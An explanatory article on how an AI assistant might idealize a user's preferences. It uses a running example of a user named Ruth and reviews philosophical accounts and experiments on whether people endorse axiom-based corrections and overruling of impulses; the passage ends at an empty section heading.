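# How people want their own preferences idealized before an AI serves them

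## What does it mean to idealize someone's preferences?

Idealizing a person's preferences means replacing the ones she has with the ones she would have after some correction, such as learning more or calming down. Philosophers and economists developed the idea to explain how a person can want what is bad for her if her own preferences alone determine what is good for her. Designers of artificial intelligence face the same problem because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what she wants, and what she does, what she says and what she thinks on reflection often conflict. Psychologists, economists and experimental philosophers have asked people which corrections to their own preferences they would accept. Most of those experiments did not involve AI, so applying their results to AI requires a further inference.

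Suppose an AI assistant manages a user's news feed, savings and calendar. In the evenings the user, Ruth, clicks on stories that make her furious. The stock market frightens her, so she keeps her savings in a bank account, though she will not need them for twenty-five years. For two months she has put off a conversation with her brother about who will look after their mother, moving the reminder to the following week every Sunday evening. The assistant has a record of all this, and what it should do next depends on which of Ruth's preferences it serves.

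### Preferences about preferences

A first-order preference is a preference between things or actions, such as preferring a furious story to a dull one, or cash to shares. A second-order preference is about one's own preferences, such as wishing to be less drawn to furious stories. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the distinction its standard form in 1971, though he wrote about desires rather than preferences. He held that many animals have desires and some even seem to deliberate, but only humans appear able to want to have different desires.

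Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One wishes that the craving did not move him, and feels it as a force acting against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has never considered whether he wants to be moved by it. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from the stronger attitude of wanting that desire to be the one that moves you, which he called a "second-order volition". A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but have no wish to take the drug.

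Ruth resembles the unwilling addict when she reads the news, since she wishes the angry stories did not draw her in. She also wishes she wanted to talk to her brother. But she has never asked herself whether she would rather be less afraid of shares. An assistant that followed her second-order preferences would therefore have guidance on her feed and calendar but not on her savings.

Idealization can apply to Ruth's savings because we can ask what she would want if she knew more about shares, even if she has never wondered about it. But the answer is a conjecture about conditions that do not hold, whereas her endorsement is a fact about Ruth as she is. Endorsement here means her approval of a preference, or of a correction to it, when someone asks her to consider it. She can also endorse a correction and dislike its result, as many people do when they want the facts about an investment and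 then dislike the conclusion they support.

### Four recipes

The simplest way to idealize someone's preferences is to correct for missing information. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences, which show in their choices and words, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi argued that welfare economics and ethics should count informed preferences.

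Harsanyi found that information was not quite enough. A compulsive hand-washer may know every relevant fact and go on washing, and some people talk themselves into preferences they think are fashionable. Harsanyi called both kinds of preference spurious and refused to count them. He let drug addicts judge their own addiction. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows it by seeking help, that is his informed preference, even if he rarely manages to act on it. If he decides the opposite after equally careful thought, Harsanyi accepts that decision too.

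The philosopher Richard Brandt specified a process by which information is supposed to change a person's desires. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though no therapist offers it as a treatment. As the philosopher James Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt ruled out the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation, since any of these could introduce someone else's values along with the facts. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise.

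Under that last definition, some desires and aversions count as rational because they were learned so early and firmly that no amount of information would change them. Brandt accepted this odd consequence. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to his health would pass Brandt's test. If Ruth's father lost everything in a crash when she was six, and her fear persists after the assistant has shown her every chart it can, the test would count her fear as rational too.

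In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2003) treats the informed self as an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and faultless skill in choosing means to his ends, and calls the result A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach, craves milk. He is dehydrated and does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy clear fluids, but would still want him to want them.

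In cases like Ruth's, asking what her idealized self would advise gives a different answer from asking what that self would choose for herself. A perfectly informed Ruth who never panicked might put all her own money into shares. But she could well recommend something less risky to the actual Ruth, who might panic in the next crash and sell at the bottom.

Only one of the four recipes, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), was meant for a machine from the start. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humankind would have if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were", but only where those wishes converge. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. In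 a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In truth he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred, properly understood, wants.

Yudkowsky also offers a rough measure of how far a correction takes someone from her current views. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks a human helping another human should stay at a short distance, and should defer to the person if she has heard the argument and still disagrees. He does not think this rule is safe for a machine with the powers of a genie, though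 he wants the more distant versions of a person to have far more power to veto than to command.

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation itself to proceed as people wish it to, so the AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included before working out what follows from it. This part of the proposal bears directly on the experiments because it makes people's opinions about corrections part of the procedure, and researchers can collect those opinions.

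### What an assistant could follow

Idealized preferences are one target among several. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things with which an AI could be aligned, and Ruth's assistant would behave differently under each:

- Instructions: it does what she tells it to do, and moves the reminder every Sunday for as long as she asks.
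- Expressed intentions: it does what she means. When she asks for "something to read", it does not take this as a request for whatever holds her attention longest.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows that she prefers. She gets more fury and no shares, and the reminder might as well disappear.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
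- Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her, which could mean investing the savings even if no amount of information would bring her to want that.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as Ruth or her society defines it. Her mother's and brother's claims now count in their own right.

Gabriel's abstract uses the term "ideal preferences" for the fourth item. In a plainer sense, an ideal preference is the answer a person gives when psychologists ask what she would ideally choose, as opposed to what she is actually inclined to choose. Psychologists can get this answer from the person as she is, without imagining a hypothetical Ruth. A stated preference is a broader category that includes anything she says she prefers.

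Much existing technology leans towards revealed preferences, because behaviour is the data a system has. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values. Gabriel also objects that any observed behaviour fits many different sets of goals, so inferring goals from it requires assumptions about how rational people are. He adds that people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little.

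Moving to informed preferences addresses some of this, but it requires applying what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to observable preferences. It also keeps any cruel or self-destructive aims that a person would still have with full information. The choice of target affects the choice of training method. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), inferring goals from behaviour serves revealed preferences, while methods that try to subtract cognitive biases come closer to informed ones.

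### Five kinds of correction

Making someone's preferences "rational and informed" involves several operations, and a person may welcome one but refuse another. *On the limits of idealized values* uses short cases to distinguish some of them.

Ron and Fred need their preferences corrected with more information. Restoring consistency means removing conflicts with a choice axiom, a general rule of consistent choice such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, choose A over C". Francene breaks this rule because she would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. The rule doesn't determine which of these three preferences she should give up.

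Discounting an impulse means giving less weight to what someone wants in the moment. For example, Ernesto's hand is trapped under a boulder, and he will die unless he cuts it off. He cannot bear to, but he would want himself to do it if he could step back and reflect. Removing a bias means correcting a systematic error of judgement, such as overrating dangers that are easy to picture. Changing feelings or character means changing the person who has the preferences, as when Yudkowsky imagines Fred with less hatred.

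The boundaries between kinds of idealization are not sharp. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano, though he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. He already knows the relevant facts, so this correction falls somewhere between informing him and changing how he feels.

For Ruth's assistant, the five corrections come out as quite different orders:

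| Correction | News feed | Savings | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Show her how many hours the angry stories took last month, and which were false; then let her choose | Show her what inflation does to cash over twenty-five years and how far shares have fallen in crashes; then let her choose | Tell her that her mother's lease ends in June; then let her choose |
| Restoring consistency | Point out that she ranks reports above headlines, headlines above angry stories, and angry stories above reports; have her break the circle | Point out that her pension holds the very fund she refuses for her savings; bring the two into line, in either direction | Point out that she wants the talk to happen before June and rejects every date before June; have her give up one or the other |
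| Discounting impulses | Follow the choices she makes in the morning and ignore the late-night clicks | Leave the cash alone, since her fear is steady and no passing urge | Refuse to move the reminder on a Sunday evening; accept a change she makes at a calmer hour |
| Removing biases | Estimate how far alarming news draws her beyond its importance, and rank stories without that pull | Estimate how much more a loss weighs with her than an equal gain, take out the difference, and invest accordingly | Correct her forecast of how badly the talk will go, and schedule it by the corrected forecast |
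| Changing feelings or character | Choose stories that make her slower to anger over the months | Invest a very small sum and raise it as her fear fades | Rehearse the talk with her until she dreads it less |

The assistant cannot work out from Ruth's behaviour alone which row applies. Her fear of shares could come from not knowing the figures or from a bias about losses. It could also be a feeling she would gladly lose. Or she may value sleeping well more than a larger pension, in which case there is nothing to correct. The rows also differ in how much they leave her to decide. She can ignore information the assistant gives her, but the assistant could remove a bias from its model of her preferences and move the money without her noticing.

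### Endorsement, authority and measurement

Researchers can test empirically which of these corrections people endorse. For example, they can describe the late-night clicks to Ruth and ask whether she wants the assistant to ignore them, or they can offer her the choice and observe what she does.

Even if Ruth and nearly everyone in her position said yes, a survey could not settle whether the assistant should follow her considered opinion over her clicks, because that is a question about authority. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any clear authority over what an AI should do, because people can be mistaken in what they choose and in what they believe. The same reason applies to endorsements. Philosophers also dispute whether a better-informed Ruth has any claim to speak for the present one.

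Measurement is a separate problem, because a machine can't use even an authoritative endorsement until someone turns it into data. The common way to train language models on human feedback is to have people rate or compare a model's answers. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), this method treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike. Ruth's approval of an angry headline and her approval of a plan for her mother's care would become the same kind of training data.

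*Constructive Alignment* (2026) attempts a formal definition. It scores a whole course of events, τ, from the standpoint of the preferences that the person holds at a chosen date T, written θ_T:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

The score is high when Ruth would, at that date, judge some readily available revision of events preferable, and low when she stably endorses what happened, so lower is better. The date matters a great deal because if the assistant has spent a year making Ruth fonder of outrage, she will grade it in December using preferences it helped to produce. *Constructive Alignment* mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period, but adopts the fixed date for simplicity. It also leaves open how to elicit the judgement, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine her preferences when they conflict. For Ruth, this means somebody still has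 to decide whether to ask her or infer the answer from her behaviour, whether the question covers her savings or only her feed, and what to record if she is glad she finally spoke to her brother but resents the assistant for making her do it.

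## Do people want an algorithm to correct their inconsistent choices?

An assistant could make someone's choices consistent using only a record of their past choices. It would not need to know which of Ruth's angry stories were false, or how far shares fell in the last crash. Whether Ruth would want this depends on whether she sees a conflict between her choices as a mistake, and decision theorists have disagreed since the early 1950s about whether such conflicts are mistakes.

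In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between hypothetical gambles. Savage's choices violated one of the axioms of his own theory of rational choice. He thought it over, changed his choices, and later wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

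The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which of the two men was more typical. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave people gambles like Allais's, showed them written arguments about their choices, and let them choose again. Few people who had broken the axiom changed their minds. But the study had only 29 participants and no real money at stake, so a follower of Savage could reasonably wait for better evidence.

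### The axioms

The axioms at issue concern lotteries, meaning lists of money prizes with a probability attached to each. Economists write p ≻ q when a person chooses lottery p over lottery q, and C(S) for the lottery she chooses from a set S. Four axioms matter most for the experiments:

- Transitivity, the rule that Francene's circle of holiday cities breaks: in symbols, p ≻ q and q ≻ r ⇒ p ≻ r.
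- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if she picks p when p, q and r are on offer, she also picks p when only p and q are. In symbols, p = C({p, q, r}) ⇒ p = C({p, q}).
- Independence: if she chooses p over q, she makes the same choice after someone mixes a third lottery r into both in the same proportion. In symbols, p ≻ q ⇒ λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r, for any λ above 0 and up to 1. The expression λp + (1 − λ)r stands for a lottery that leads to p with probability λ and to r otherwise.
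- First-order stochastic dominance: if p gives at least as good a chance as q of winning more than x, whatever amount x is, and a better chance for some x, she chooses p. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that p and q pay x or less, then 1 − P(x) ≥ 1 − Q(x) for every x, with a strict inequality somewhere, ⇒ p ≻ q.

Allais designed his gambles to challenge the independence axiom. In the version usually quoted, the first choice is between a certain one million and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

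The conflict is easier to see if the payoffs depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay a million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whichever option you take. Tickets 1 to 11 present the same choice in both problems. One option pays a million on all eleven, and the other pays five million on ten of them and nothing on the last. Independence, with λ = 0.11, therefore requires the same answer in both problems. People who defend the mixed answer point out that giving up a certain million would be hard to live with, while neither option in the second problem guarantees any money.

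### Letting a rule decide

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, about the rules before showing them any lottery to which a rule applied. The subjects saw eighteen rules one at a time, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries that paid between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let the rule determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves.

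Subjects who selected a rule were really delegating a choice to a simple algorithm. Suppose a subject had selected transitivity and the dice picked that decision for payment. She would choose between A and B and between B and C. If she took A and then B, she would get A over C without choosing between them. If she had not selected transitivity, she would choose between A and C herself. The instructions told subjects to leave a rule unselected if they thought it would sometimes deny them their favourite option.

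Six of the rules were axioms: the four above, consistency (someone who chooses A over B does so every time) and branch independence (if two mixtures share a common part, replacing that part in both leaves the choice unchanged). Another six were the same axioms with the conclusion reversed. Reversed transitivity, for instance, gives C rather than A to a person who has chosen A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six meaningless rules so that subjects would be less likely to notice that each axiom was paired with its reverse.

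The reversed rules served as a control, because someone who selected rules to please the experimenters or to avoid the effort of choosing would have selected the reversed ones too. Subjects selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10%.

Subjects then made 33 lottery choices, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not selected it broke it 24% of the time. The difference could easily be chance.

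In the last stage, subjects saw each of their conflicts on a single screen, which showed the rule they had selected, the lottery choices that broke it and an explanation of the conflict. They could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or do neither. Subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of the 468 conflicts with real axioms, renounced the axiom in 13% and left everything as it was in 37%. In the remaining few, they made some other change. When the conflict was with a reversed rule, subjects dropped the rule more often (35%) than they changed their choices to fit it (20%).

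Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood what the axiom and her choices imply. By that definition, the lottery choices in 47% of the conflicts were mistakes. An assistant that silently repaired all 468 conflicts in the axiom's favour would have made the same change as the subject only in those cases. In 13% it would have enforced a rule the subject was about to abandon, and in more than a third it would have resolved a conflict the subject had looked at and left alone.

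The unresolved conflicts are hard to interpret. Tiredness probably explains some of them. In a variant where subjects had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. In the main experiment, the rise was smaller, from 31% to 40%, and could be due to chance. People can also hold a rule in general but make an exception to it, and in decisions that don't involve lotteries, they sometimes keep a choice they admit is mistaken.

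A follow-up with 500 online participants, which tested only independence, casts more doubt on the idea that people correct towards the axiom because they have thought harder. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lotteries to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but it is not what Savage would have predicted. Participants also changed their lotteries to fit the reversed version of independence as often as they did to fit the real one (31% of conflicts in both cases).

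### Reconsidering retirement

Ruth's savings have more in common with the choices in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The outcomes were amounts they could spend each year from the age of 65. The survey posed the same choice in different forms, such as a two-stage gamble and the equivalent single-stage gamble, with the probabilities multiplied together. When a student answered the two forms differently, she saw both answers side by side and said whether it made sense for them to be the same or to differ. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

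About half of these screens showed pairs of answers that already agreed, which measured how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 1.9% of the time when their answers agreed and 46.0% of the time when they conflicted. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies between forms had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circles like Francene's from 38.1% to 5.3%.

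Benjamin and colleagues admit that any procedure that explains a violation to people also hints at the answer the experimenter wants. The 1.9% figure rules out idle revising, but the students may still have revised to look sensible once they saw the conflict on the screen. Reassuringly, their average risk aversion did not shift systematically as they revised, though the estimates are noisy. An adviser who used this method to make Ruth's investment choices more consistent would therefore not obviously be biasing them toward shares.

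Over the two sessions, the students' choices became no more consistent with one axiom, which Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals". Under this axiom, a choice should not depend on comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. Allais's defenders make much the same comparison when they say it would be painful to lose a million one could have had for certain.

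### Some axioms and not others

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's code on the original data and got the same numbers. Their objection is to the pooling. The analysis treated each conflict as a separate piece of evidence, so a subject with ten conflicts counted ten times. An axiom with four lottery questions also weighed more than an axiom with one. Bayle and colleagues calculated instead, for each person and each rule that she had both selected and broken, how much of the violation she repaired by changing her lotteries:

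reconciliation rate = (θ_pre − θ_post) / θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the share of the relevant choices that broke the rule before revision, and θ_post is the share that still broke it afterwards. Someone who broke a rule in two questions out of four and repaired one of them would score (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5. Only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, had reliably higher rates than their reversed versions.

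This doesn't show that people reject the other four axioms. In conflicts with the consistency axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their lotteries 79% of the time, more than for any other axiom. But few subjects selected the reversed rule, so it produced only seven conflicts, too few for a reliable comparison. The weak results for stochastic dominance and independence are harder to dismiss, since subjects changed their lotteries in only 29% and 34% of those conflicts.

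Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people repaired 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of the reversed rule. The effect is therefore real for this axiom, but much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the average rate was 71%.

In the new experiment, 78% of participants selected the axiom, but 51% also selected its reverse. The reversed rule gives you q rather than p because you have just picked p over q and r, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting that after thinking about it. If half the sample selected it anyway, many participants presumably endorsed the real axiom without much thought either, which should worry anyone who plans to collect endorsements online.

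Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity may explain why the axioms differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence using mixtures of lotteries, and people may not see a violation of such an axiom even when it is pointed out. But Bayle and colleagues also interpret the persistent violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. The two explanations call for opposite responses from an assistant, because a person who hasn't understood the axiom might welcome a better explanation, while a person who understands and rejects it wants her choices left alone. The reconciliation rate can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it would be the same in both.

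### Why someone might refuse the better lottery

Regret is the best-studied reason for breaking an axiom on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, illustrate it with two lotteries that pay in euros. A random draw decides which of four states occurs, and the state fixes what each lottery pays:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
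|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| L1 pays | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 pays | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

L1 pays at least €9 in states 2 and 3, which have a combined probability of 62%. L2 pays at least €9 in states 1, 2 and 4, which have a combined probability of 58%. Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. L1 therefore dominates L2, because it gives a better chance of winning something and an equal chance of winning the top prize. Its average payoff is also higher, at €9.78 (0.42 × 9 + 0.20 × 30) compared with €9.42 (0.38 × 9 + 0.20 × 30).

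Now suppose you choose L1 and state 4 comes up. You get nothing, and you know that L2 would have paid €30. L2's largest shortfall is €21, in state 2, where you get €9 and L1 would have paid €30. Each lottery also has a €9 shortfall, L1 in state 1 and L2 in state 3.

If regret grew in proportion to the shortfall, L1 would still be the better choice, because its average shortfall is €7.62 and that of L2 is €7.98. But people may regret large shortfalls more than in proportion. If, for illustration, regret grows with the square of the shortfall, the average regret is 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.58 for L1 and 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.22 for L2. A person who subtracts k times this regret from the average payoff prefers L2 when k × (194.58 − 122.22) exceeds 9.78 − 9.42, that is, when k is greater than about 0.005. Even a slight dislike of large shortfalls is enough, because L1 pays only 36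 cents more on average. In an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose L2.

A defender of the axiom can reply that "nothing, after turning down €30" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". If we count them as different outcomes, L1 no longer dominates L2, and the person who fears regret has broken no rule. But then an assistant could not use the axiom alone to identify a mistake. The assistant would first have to know how she would feel about every prize she might miss.

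### When people break the rules on purpose

Herweg and colleagues built their experiment around lotteries of this kind, which gave people a reason to break an axiom. Their main sample was 237 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. They followed Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but left out the reversed rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". They tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, and explained each with an example about ice cream.

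Fewer people wanted help, and they selected the assistants 61% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. As in Ohio, selecting an axiom did not make people less likely to break it.

At the revision stage, each subject reviewed all her choices relating to an axiom together, whether or not they broke it. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if she ended up endorsing the axiom and making choices that all obeyed it, and as intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and still breaking it. With 237 subjects and four axioms, there were 948 cases. In 59% of these the subject never broke the axiom, and another 16% were too mixed to interpret. The remaining quarter or so were clearly either mistakes or intentional violations, and nearly 70% of these were intentional. Stochastic dominance was the exception,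 with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

The two laboratory experiments look quite different axiom by axiom:

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: selected the rule | In conflicts: changed lotteries to fit it | Herweg and colleagues: selected the assistant | Clear violations that were intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 83% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 68% | 73% |
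| Consistency | 85% | 79% | 54% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 40% | 91% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | not tested | not tested |

People in Ohio were least willing to repair violations of stochastic dominance, but in Bonn violations of that axiom were the most likely to be mistakes. The lotteries probably explain much of this difference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's problems offered lottery A, with a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19, and lottery B, with a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19. B dominates A, but people who compare them line by line see $16 against $3 and are drawn to A. Herweg and colleagues liken such problems to optical illusions. Nielsen and Rehbeck also illustrated the dominance rule with mixtures of lotteries, which may have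 made the error hard to see even after an explanation.

The consistency axiom also differed slightly between the two experiments. In Ohio it meant making the same choice when an identical choice was repeated, while in Bonn it meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same prizes with the same probabilities, even if they paid out in different states of the world. Someone who fears regret has a reason to violate the Bonn rule.

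### What could produce the disagreement

Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, which excluded anyone who had disliked the axiom from the start. Herweg and colleagues included these people. When they removed everyone who had not initially selected the axiom, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about thirty percentage points for each axiom. It fell to 13% for stochastic dominance, and for transitivity and consistency, mistakes and intentional violations became about equally common.

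Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they suit different situations. Nielsen and Rehbeck's suits an assistant that finds a conflict after its user has asked it to keep her consistent. Herweg and colleagues' is better for deciding whether an assistant should enforce consistency on everyone by default, without being asked.

Herweg and colleagues' label "intentional" may be too strong. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who leaves a rule unselected may still agree with it and expect to follow it anyway, or may simply like making her own choices. A student in Bonn who accepted transitivity but preferred to choose for herself, slipped once and did not bother to revise would count as having broken it intentionally. Herweg and colleagues have a partial answer. In 29% of the violations they call intentional, subjects had changed their verdict on the axiom between the first stage and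 the last, compared with 3% of the mistakes. So a fair number of people did reconsider, but inertia could still explain the remaining 71%.

Other differences between the studies are harder to separate, and nobody has yet varied them one by one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects may have selected the real axioms more often partly because those axioms looked more attractive beside the absurd reversed ones. They also revised one conflict at a time and saw a message saying their choices broke the rule. In Bonn, subjects saw all the relevant choices together and read only what the assistant would have picked.

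To test the effect of the display, Herweg and colleagues showed a further 112 people each lottery's prizes and probabilities in order, without the states, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done. None of them chose a dominated lottery. In the ordered list, it is plain that L1 and L2 both offer a 20% chance of €30 and that L1 has the better odds of €9. For the other three axioms, the intentional share stayed high, between 71% and 87%, so the visible threat of regret cannot be the only reason people in Bonn kept their violations.

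Humphrey and Kruse reused Slovic and Tversky's method with real payments and far more participants. They gave people arguments about the choices they had just made, instead of an abstract rule, and then let them choose again. Bayle and colleagues report that people still violated the independence axiom after reading Savage's argument for it. Herweg and colleagues think the specific arguments matter because they bring out the motives people might have for breaking the rule, which an abstract picture of coloured circles does not.

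An assistant would face the same choice of presentation with Ruth. If it mentioned only the conflict between her pension and her savings, she might well agree to bring the two into line. She might decide to leave both as they are if it also mentioned that she sees her savings balance every week and her pension statement once a year, and so would lose more sleep over a fall in her savings. Both descriptions are accurate, but the preference the assistant records could depend on which one it gave her.

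## Do people want their impulses overruled?

Francene's preferences among holiday cities are circular whenever anyone asks her, but Ruth's preferences about news change with the hour. At breakfast she would rather read careful reporting, and at eleven at night she clicks on whatever makes her furious. An assistant that discounted impulses would follow her ideal preference, for careful reporting, over her actual one at night. Many people have conflicts like hers. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

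### A plan that reverses

One cause is present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever they can have immediately. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, asked nearly 1,800 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month. Minutes later they asked them to choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Waiting an extra month earns 100 pesos in both cases, but 27.5% of the clients were less patient in the first choice than in the second.

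Economists often model present bias by multiplying the value of anything that is not immediate by a number β, which is below 1. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated an average β of 0.55 for members of an American gym. Suppose someone with that β decides in January between 200 pesos in July and 300 in August, and ignore any other discounting:

- In January, the July money is worth 0.55 × 200 = 110 to her and the August money 0.55 × 300 = 165, so she plans to wait until August.
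- In July, the 200 pesos are immediate and worth the full 200, while the 300 are still worth 165. She takes the 200.

The gym members believed that their β was much higher, about 0.84 on average. Someone with that belief would predict in January that the 300 pesos would be worth 252 to her in July. She would expect to keep to her plan and see no need for help. People with such impulses will want a restriction for this reason only if they know they have them.

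Some reversals are not present bias. Another 19.8% of the bank's clients were patient about the near choice and impatient about the distant one. Ashraf and colleagues attribute most of those reversals to noise, which presumably also explains some of the 27.5% who reversed in the other direction.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for people's actual preferences and another for their ideal ones. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

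The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the actual and ideal ratings for ten of the articles. The only inputs were a person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42. The recommender could therefore estimate a new user's ideals without asking about them, but only because an earlier group had stated theirs. The design is consistent with *Recommended Selves* (2026), which argues that nobody can infer second-order preferences from behavioural data alone.

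In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on their group, this was the article the model predicted they would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. They gave their opinion of the recommendation and chose between reading it and reading a random article from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, regardless of their choice, and rated the experience.

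Both tailored recommenders beat the random one on every measure. To compare them with each other, Khambatta and colleagues looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. The actual-preference recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

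| Measure (1 to 7 unless marked) | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

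The benefits of the ideal-preference articles were much the same for people who had chosen to read the recommendation and people who had not.

The biggest gain was in feeling better off, but it is also the least surprising, because a person who says she would ideally read about personal finance has nearly said that reading about it would do her good. Willingness to pay is a more independent measure, but nobody had to pay, and the difference was 35 cents.

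The choice of articles also favoured the ideal-preference recommender. The researchers picked the ten partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot. For people in the training study, the ideal-preference recommender's suggestions would have scored much higher than the other recommender's on how much people ideally wanted to read them (65 against 50), and only slightly lower on how much they actually wanted to (52 against 57). Following their ideals would therefore have meant giving up little of what they felt like reading. Ruth might have to give up a good deal more at eleven at night, and an experiment with one article could not show whether she would come back to such a feed the next evening.

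### Feeds outside the laboratory

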